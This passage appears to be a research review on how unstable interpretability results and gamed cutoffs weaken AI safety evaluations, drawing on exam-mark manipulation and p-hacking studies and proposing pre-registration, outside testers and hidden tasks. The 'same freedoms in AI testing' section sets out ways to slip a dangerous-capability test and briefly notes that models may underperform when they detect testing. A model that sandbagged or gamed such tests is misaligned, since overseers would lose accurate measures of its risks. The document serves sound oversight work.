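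Changing the method had a larger effect than changing the sample. In one small Llama model, some circuits had less than 10% overlap with the most typical circuit for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that even the order in which a search program visits components within a layer can substantially change the result.

Better methods can reduce this noise. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) presents a way of scoring edges that gives equally or more stable circuits when the prompts are resampled. In image models, the method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) produced circuits that overlapped by more than 95% between runs, even for the ten least stable kinds of image.

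But Wu and colleagues also found that a model really uses different circuits for differently worded versions of a task. Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants, such as sentences with two people and with three. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. When circuits differ for this reason, a more precise method will not make them match. Researchers would have to describe several mechanisms or limit their claim to the wordings they tested.

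### Scores for written explanations

Researchers often find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. One language model reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation of it. Another then uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active, and the explanation's score measures how good those predictions are.

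Some interpretability researchers turn scores into pass-fail results. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a system in which an explanation passes the input test only if it scores at least 0.8 both on how well it covers the inputs that activate the feature and on how well it excludes those that don't. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) gave a language model five stretches of protein, four of which activated a feature, and asked it to find the odd one out. They called a feature interpretable if the model was right at least half the time, and 17 of 141 features passed.

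With 40 trials per feature, a cutoff of half means 20 correct answers. Guessing would give 8 on average, and 13 would be significantly better than guessing at the 5% level, so a cutoff based on statistical significance would have been much easier to pass. One feature failed with a score of 0.42 but did respond to zinc-binding sites in proteins, as its explanation had predicted. A separate cutoff, on how reliably a feature reappears when the autoencoder is retrained, would have excluded four of the five features that the researchers linked to known functional sites.

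Errors occur in both directions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows eight features whose explanations scored above 0.9 but which never responded to new texts written to activate them, though the new texts may have been at fault for three of these. It also shows features with scores of 0.6 or less that mostly looked interpretable to a human reader.

#### Four scores and four changes of procedure

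In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature keeps its score when researchers change details of the procedure. They used two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and four scores. Simulation measures how well the explanation predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word or part of a word. Detection measures how well it identifies passages that activate the feature, and fuzzing does the same for marked words within a passage. Purity measures whether the feature responds strongly only to the concept in the explanation.

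The table gives the intraclass correlation when one part of the procedure changed, with Pythia first and Apertus second. A value near 1 means features kept their scores, and a value near or below 0 means the scores were no more consistent than chance.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example texts | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
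| Collection of texts | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

Van der Ben and colleagues adopt Koo and Li's bands, in which good reliability starts at 0.75. They also propose a stability check with a pass mark of 0.50, but add that lower values can be acceptable in some applications.

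The bands hardly matter for the first two rows, because the whole 95% interval is below 0.50 in 15 of the 16 cases and nearly any standard would find the scores unreliable. (Scores can also differ between texts because a feature is specialised, but they differed even between two general collections of web pages.) The bands matter most when a different model writes the explanations. Detection's 0.747 counts as moderate because it is 0.003 below the cutoff for good, but its interval runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Purity fails the check at 0.480 (interval 0.32 to 0.63), and simulation passes at 0.568 (0.36 to 0.73). The intervals for purity and simulation overlap so much that the different verdicts mean little.

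A pass at 0.50 is also a low standard for selecting individual features, since half the variation in scores is then noise. Researchers could reduce this noise by averaging scores over several random sets of texts. By the formula for averaging raters, 14 sets would raise the reliability of detection on Pythia from 0.178 to about 0.75. Averaging would not help simulation or purity, because their correlations were below zero.

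Together, these four parts of the procedure explained more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did, for every score and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of texts alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. This is a serious problem for studies that use the scores to show that one type is better than another, although these studies compare averages over many features, which cancels out much of the random noise. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four collections of texts.

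The results for averages are still a reason for caution. On Pythia, two types of autoencoder differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but by only 0.01 on fuzzing, so whether a researcher finds a difference could depend on which score they use.

### Reporting every result

Researchers can report the whole curve of faithfulness against circuit size instead of choosing one size. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve by the area under it. They designed this measure to compare search methods, and it works well for that because nobody has to decide which individual circuit is good enough.

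However, the area also depends on a less visible choice of how much weight to give each circuit size. In their formula, circuits with up to 5% of the edges account for only about 5% of the area, although researchers are usually most interested in small circuits. A single area can also hide a change in which model does better as circuits grow. Elimadi's normally trained model had the larger area (0.87 against 0.60) because its curve rose faster at small sizes, even though it needed eight times as many edges to reach 95%. Readers could see both facts from the full curves.

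Mahale's approach comes from multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes two ways to read the results, one focused on the spread of the answers and the other on which choices caused it. Mahale's 41% is a reading of the first kind, and it depends on which options were included. One performance measure supplied 52% of the usable combinations because the other three rejected most circuits. Removing that measure, or adding two more like it, could change the leading statement even if the model stayed the same. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a warning that most such analyses don't justify the alternatives they include and that uncurated ones can become "black holes".

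The second way of reading is less sensitive to this problem and more useful for improving a method. For example, it showed that fixing the measure of performance would reduce disagreement more than fixing any other choice.

Cutoffs tend to return when researchers draw conclusions. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes the same network under several settings and records how often each edge survives. Edges that always survive are labelled "core", those that survive at least half the time "contingent", and the rest "noise". Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable. These summaries still discard less information than reporting a single circuit does, particularly if researchers publish the frequencies as well as the labels.

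An auditor who has to accept or reject a company's explanation needs a cutoff, but with the full results the auditor can choose one that suits the purpose. A circuit with 70% faithfulness might be enough for deciding where to look first for a fault, while showing that no other part of the model contributes much would require 95% or more. The auditor could then read the required circuit size off the curve of faithfulness against size.

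The auditor could also check the company's claim with little effort by rerunning the analysis under settings drawn at random from an agreed list. If 14 runs in a row supported the claim, the auditor could rule out, at the 5% level, that fewer than 80% of the settings support it. Ruling out a share below 95% would take 59 such runs. The auditor or a standards body should write the list, since the company could otherwise leave out settings that contradict its claim.

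Vague statements are easier to agree on, so agreement alone isn't enough. Mahale's simplest statement for members of the public had only two possible versions, and the leading one reached 73%. A statement with only one possible version would reach 100% but give the public no information. An auditor should therefore check how often random sets with the same number of edges produce the same statement, and give the company credit only for agreement above that rate.

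## How cutoffs are gamed, and whether judgement is safer

A regulator who accepts an explanation only if 80% of analyses support it gives companies a number to aim for. Some will reach it honestly, and others may adjust their analysis until it gets to 81%. Given enough results, an outsider can detect this adjustment from the results alone, because honest results shouldn't cluster just above the cutoff.

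Suppose the pass mark is 65 and, if papers were marked honestly, 100 pupils would get each mark from 60 to 65. If examiners raise 220 of the 500 near misses to 65, 320 pupils end up on 65 and only 280 on the five marks below. A chart of the marks would then show a gap of 220 pupils just below the pass mark and a surplus of 220 at it. If the examiners had lost those 220 papers instead, the chart would show the gap but no surplus.

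### Exam marks in New York

New York's high-school students take the Regents exams, which are marked from 0 to 100. In the early 2000s they needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for a basic diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one. Unusually, teachers at each student's own school marked the exams.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million of these exams, which about 515,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each mark, leaving out the marks around 55 and 65, and compared the curve with the actual counts. They estimate that teachers lifted about 6% of all exams over a pass mark, and 44% of the exams that were close enough for a small change to matter.

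Selective publication can't explain the surplus, because the city's records included fails as well as passes, and the shortfall below each pass mark was about as large as the surplus above it. Retakes by students who had failed might also produce extra bare passes, so Dee and colleagues counted only first attempts. Students could hardly aim for exactly 65, because only the markers had the charts that convert raw points into marks.

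Re-marking was the most plausible innocent cause. State rules required a second marking of maths and science exams that scored 60 to 64, and a second marker may correct mistakes. But honest corrections would lower some marks and raise others, and they wouldn't so often produce a score of exactly 65. Younger pupils in the city also took high-stakes tests, which the state marked centrally, and the distribution of their marks had no jump at the cutoff.

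According to Andrews (2016), in *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*, an early version of the analysis led to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation and then to major reforms. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking near misses, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the marking at a few central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

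Dee and colleagues think that many teachers lifted marks to spare students the consequences of failing. The teachers don't seem to have been protecting themselves, since schools that had missed their official targets lifted 44.1% of the marginal exams and schools that had met them lifted 43.8%. In a randomised trial of performance pay, the schools that could earn bonuses lifted slightly fewer than the others. A lifted mark raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but cut the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics. A developer's staff could likewise nudge a score under a limit because they believe the model is safe.

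### P-values just under 0.05

Published p-values are harder to interpret, because nobody has a complete record of the results that researchers left out. *Star Wars*, a 2016 paper by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, collected 50,000 tests published in three leading economics journals between 2005 and 2011. There were many p-values above 0.25, few between 0.25 and 0.10, and a bump just below 0.05. Journals' preference for significant results could have thinned out the middle range, but Brodeur and colleagues argued that it could not explain the whole pattern. They concluded that 10% to 20% of the results just under a cutoff were there because researchers had chosen a favourable analysis. Gorajek and Malin (2021), in *Comment on "Star Wars"*, questioned several of the method's assumptions, gathered data to check them, and supported the original conclusions.

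Unpublished manuscripts make it possible to separate what authors do from what journals do. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) took 20,206 test statistics from papers submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, including papers it rejected. If journals had created the bumps by picking significant results, the submissions should have been smooth. The submissions already had bumps around the 5% and 10% cutoffs, and peer review as a whole hardly changed them. (Some of the papers may have been through review at another journal first.)

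That makes authors the more likely source, but authors can choose which results to report as well as manipulate them. In a survey that accompanied the study, about 30% of economists had abandoned a project or held back a paper in the previous five years because it found no effect. About half had at least once reported only some of their outcomes or analyses, and 18% had excluded or regrouped data after seeing what difference it made. De Gendre and Salamanca (2025) re-analysed the data in a *Reproduction Report*. The results were sensitive to some choices, such as whether to keep papers that contributed many estimates, but the re-analysis supported the main claims.

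Rounding is easy to overlook, but it can create a surplus of results just past a cutoff without any manipulation. If a paper prints an effect of 0.020 with a standard error of 0.010, the ratio is exactly 2, just past the 1.96 needed for significance at 5%. Before rounding, it could have been anything from 1.86 to 2.16. Kranz and Pütz (2022) adjusted for this problem in a comment on *Methods Matter*, an earlier count by Brodeur and two co-authors. After the adjustment, the evidence of manipulation at the 5% cutoff disappeared for studies that compare how two groups change over time, but remained for studies that use instrumental variables, another common method. In their 2022 reply, Brodeur and his co-authors called the lost result "our shakiest finding" and noted that the surplus in those studies was now larger at the 10% cutoff.

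Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2019), in *Detecting p-hacking*, gave the search for such patterns a firmer mathematical basis by deriving general conditions under which the curve of p-values, without manipulation, never rises as p increases. A curve that rises towards 0.05 therefore needs another explanation. But if journals also select what they publish, the tests detect manipulation and selection jointly and can't separate their effects.

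A smooth curve of p-values doesn't rule out p-hacking either. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) shows that pushing results over a threshold is easier to detect than always reporting the smallest p-value. To see why, suppose 10,000 researchers study effects that don't exist, and each can run two independent analyses.

| What each researcher reports | p from 0.04 to 0.05 | p from 0.05 to 0.06 | All results below 0.05 |
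|---|---|---|---|
| The first analysis, whatever it finds | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| The second analysis, but only if it is significant and the first is not | 195 | 95 | 975 |
| Whichever analysis has the smaller p-value | 191 | 189 | 975 |

Researchers who switch to another analysis only when it makes a non-significant result significant report twice as many p-values just under 0.05 as just over it. Researchers who always run both analyses and report the smaller p-value make exactly as many false discoveries, but the number of p-values they report barely changes across the 0.05 cutoff.

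### Alphas of exactly 0.70

Cronbach's alpha has a conventional cutoff of 0.70, which spread through careless citation of a textbook. Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, looked for a surplus there in three very large collections:

- more than 30,000 alphas from general psychology, extracted from a set of over 74,000 articles
- more than 89,000 from over 14,000 articles in industrial and organisational psychology
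- more than 67,000 from a database of over 60,000 psychological measures.

They found robust evidence of too many values at 0.70, and concluded that justifiable ways of building a questionnaire could not explain it.

Researchers can raise an alpha by deleting questions. Suppose five questions correlate with one another at 0.32 and a sixth correlates with each of them at only 0.10. The alpha is 0.66 for all six and 0.70 without the sixth. Removing a bad question is normal practice, and Xiao, Hau and Wang give guidelines for doing it in *Revisiting the Usage of Alpha in Scale Evaluation*. But if researchers choose what to delete and calculate the final alpha from the same people's answers, the alpha will tend to be lower in a new sample, because some questions will have looked bad only by chance.

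Hussey and colleagues name both this practice, which they call α-hacking, and publication bias as possible causes. Publication bias could play a part, because all three collections leave out unpublished scales. But an editor who insists on 0.70 should accept 0.72 just as readily, so selection alone would remove values below the cutoff without producing a spike there. A spike at 0.70 is therefore probably due at least partly to adjustment.

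### The same freedoms in AI testing

An AI developer who wants a model to pass a dangerous-capability test needs a low score, and has at least five ways to get one. Documented cases show that each is possible or has occurred, but most come from tests in which developers want high scores, and hardly any include evidence of intent.

The simplest way to game a cutoff is weak elicitation. In the invented hacking test, a model with a true success rate of 60% passes only 6% of the time. If poor instructions cut its rate to 45%, it passes 71% of the time. Anthropic itself disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, but that doesn't show that anyone wanted a lower score.

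Testers can also choose which tasks to count. The research organisation Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for models to fix, because it has validated only those on its own computers. The reason is innocent and Epoch AI states it openly, but leaving out tasks can still affect a verdict. A model that solved 387 of the 484 would score 80%, while its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 77.4% to 80.6%. With a cutoff at 78% or 80.5%, the choice of tasks could therefore decide whether the model passes. There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has dropped tasks to get a model under a danger limit.

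Repeated testing is much better documented. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few preferred companies test several versions privately and submit only the score they liked best. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most in the period studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, which on the Arena's scale is the difference between winning 50% and 64% of the votes. The researchers then submitted variants to the real site and found that even identical models could gain from repeated entries. The companies were following the site's policy, and they wanted high scores. Nobody has shown a developer running ten safety tests and reporting only the lowest score.

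There is also clear evidence that models have been trained on test items, though not that anyone cheated. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, OpenAI reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or specific wording from the problem, for some tasks. The problems come from public code that many companies use for training, so a developer can train a model on them unintentionally. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data.

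This kind of familiarity would cause false alarms in a dangerous-capability test, but false passes in a test where a high score is good, such as a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A developer could train the model to refuse the test's prompts and close variants without stopping it from answering other harmful requests.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tried to detect such familiarity from outside. One copy of a model passed a multiple-choice question to another copy, either as faithfully as possible or with parts deleted, rewritten and mixed with irrelevant text. Several models did better when they received multiple damaged versions together than when they received a single faithful one. Damage shouldn't make a question easier, so Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the fragments triggered recall of the test.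 But the experiment used only 100 questions, and the damaged versions may together preserve details that the single version lost.

Redefining the threshold is the only freedom that developers are known to have used in safety policies. Anthropic rewrote its upper weapons threshold in May 2026, although its motive is open to dispute.

Models themselves may also underperform when they detect that they are being tested.

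### Too few models for a surplus

Nobody can check AI developers the way Dee and colleagues checked teachers, because too few results fall near any one cutoff. Economists have had the same problem. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) applied a caliper test, which counts the results just above and just below a cutoff, to studies of how much pupils fell behind in the pandemic. At the standard width, only three results were close enough to count, and one was on the significant side. Even if all three had been significant, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

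At least five of Anthropic's published results came within 10% of a cutoff: Claude Opus 4.5's scores on software and research tasks, two trials measuring help with biological weapons, and the estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's research. Four of the five were on the passing side. If each side were equally likely, four or more would land on the passing side 19% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of gaming.

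If developers moved 44% of their near misses across the cutoff, as the New York teachers did, an investigator would need about 30 results near the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting it. The industry might eventually produce that many, but by then the tests and cutoffs would have changed several times. Even without those changes, results from different tests, with different margins of error, wouldn't form a single smooth curve.

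A surplus of scores just below a limit would also be ambiguous. Companies mostly publish results for models they release. If a company shelves every model that exceeds a limit, the published scores will stop at the limit, which is what the limit was meant to achieve. To distinguish this from gaming, an investigator would need the scores of the shelved models too.

### Registered plans, outside testers and hidden tasks

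Since a pattern across many models isn't available, a check has to work on one model at a time. The easiest check is to have the developer register a test plan with an outside body before testing starts. Anyone can then compare the plan with the report and ask about any missing tests.

The plan has to be detailed. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone did not appear to reduce manipulation, and many registrations lacked enough detail to limit what researchers did once they had the data. Trials that also had a full analysis plan showed fewer signs of manipulation and publication bias. Researchers who write full plans may be more careful anyway, so the plans may not explain the whole difference. An AI developer's plan would need similar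 detail, including the prompts, the tools and the treatment of runs that crash.

Outside testers who are free to use their own prompts and tools can prevent weak elicitation, which a plan can't do if weak elicitation is written into it. If the developer reports that a model solved 20 of 50 tasks and outsiders get it to solve 32, readers learn that the developer's method missed some of the model's ability, whether or not anyone intended it to.

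Hidden tasks are the best protection against training on the test. An outside body could write 100 tasks, give the developer a random 50 and keep the rest. Suppose the model solves 20 of the developer's tasks and 31 of the hidden ones. With a cutoff of 25, it passes on the developer's tasks and fails on the hidden ones. A difference that large between two random halves has a p-value of about 0.03, so results from one model are enough for a warning. Without the random split, the developer could reply that the hidden tasks were easier. Hidden tasks lose their value with use, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can record them.

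### Is open judgement harder to game?

One argument for graded evidence is that without a cutoff, nobody has a reason to push a result across it. A partial test came in mid-2016, when the journals of the American Economic Association stopped printing the stars that mark significant results. In *P-hacking and Significance Stars*, Naguib (2025) compared these journals with others before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on manipulation. An earlier version of the paper had reported a modest reduction in the surplus of results just past the 5% cutoff.

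The result doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it is a weak test of what would happen without cutoffs, because authors and reviewers could still work out which results were significant and probably still cared. It suggests that removing the visible sign of a cutoff achieves little while readers still apply the cutoff themselves. Removing cutoffs from an AI risk report could likewise achieve little if everyone who reads it looks for the word "low".

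Editors at the *Journal of Human Resources* were free to weigh everything about a paper, and the papers they rejected without review had more results bunched at the significance cutoffs than the papers they sent out. Perhaps they recognised doubtful work. The reviewers had the same freedom, but they tended to recommend papers with significant results. Brodeur and colleagues can't tell how far either group was reacting to the p-values rather than to other qualities of the papers, but expert judgement evidently didn't lean in one consistent direction.

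On New York exams with the same cutoff, teachers raised more marks in English and history, which rely heavily on essays, than in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions count for more. A 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple choice, and the distribution of its marks still jumped at the pass marks, but much less than on similar exams. Dee and colleagues had too little variation to test the effect of question format formally, but the pattern is what one would expect if discretion makes gaming easier and fixed answers make it harder without preventing it.

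Their method is also limited to detecting extra generosity around the pass mark, so it can miss other biases in judgement. If a teacher added three marks to every exam, the whole curve would shift without leaving a gap or surplus. Other studies they cite found that teachers often gave better marks to girls and to students of higher social status. A bias like that creates no step in the marks, so finding it requires another comparison, such as having strangers mark the same work without names.

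A company that describes every risk one grade too low is like a teacher who marks generously. METR could find the faults in Anthropic's staff survey because the survey, unlike an impression formed in a meeting, left a written record to inspect.

No study appears to have compared AI developers bound by cutoffs with developers who rely on judgement. Evidence from other fields suggests that gaming is easier to detect with cutoffs, but detecting it took thousands of results, which AI testing lacks. Outsiders can still compare a developer's announced cutoff with its reported score. In New York, the surplus ended when strangers marked the essays, although the pass mark stayed at 65 and the marking still required judgement.

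AI developers could apply the same remedy to written risk assessments. Outside assessors would use the same evidence to rate each threat, without seeing the company's ratings. If neither side were more lenient, there would be only about a 1% chance that the company gave the lower rating for nine out of ten separate threats. The assessors would need the unredacted evidence, which companies have so far been reluctant to share widely.
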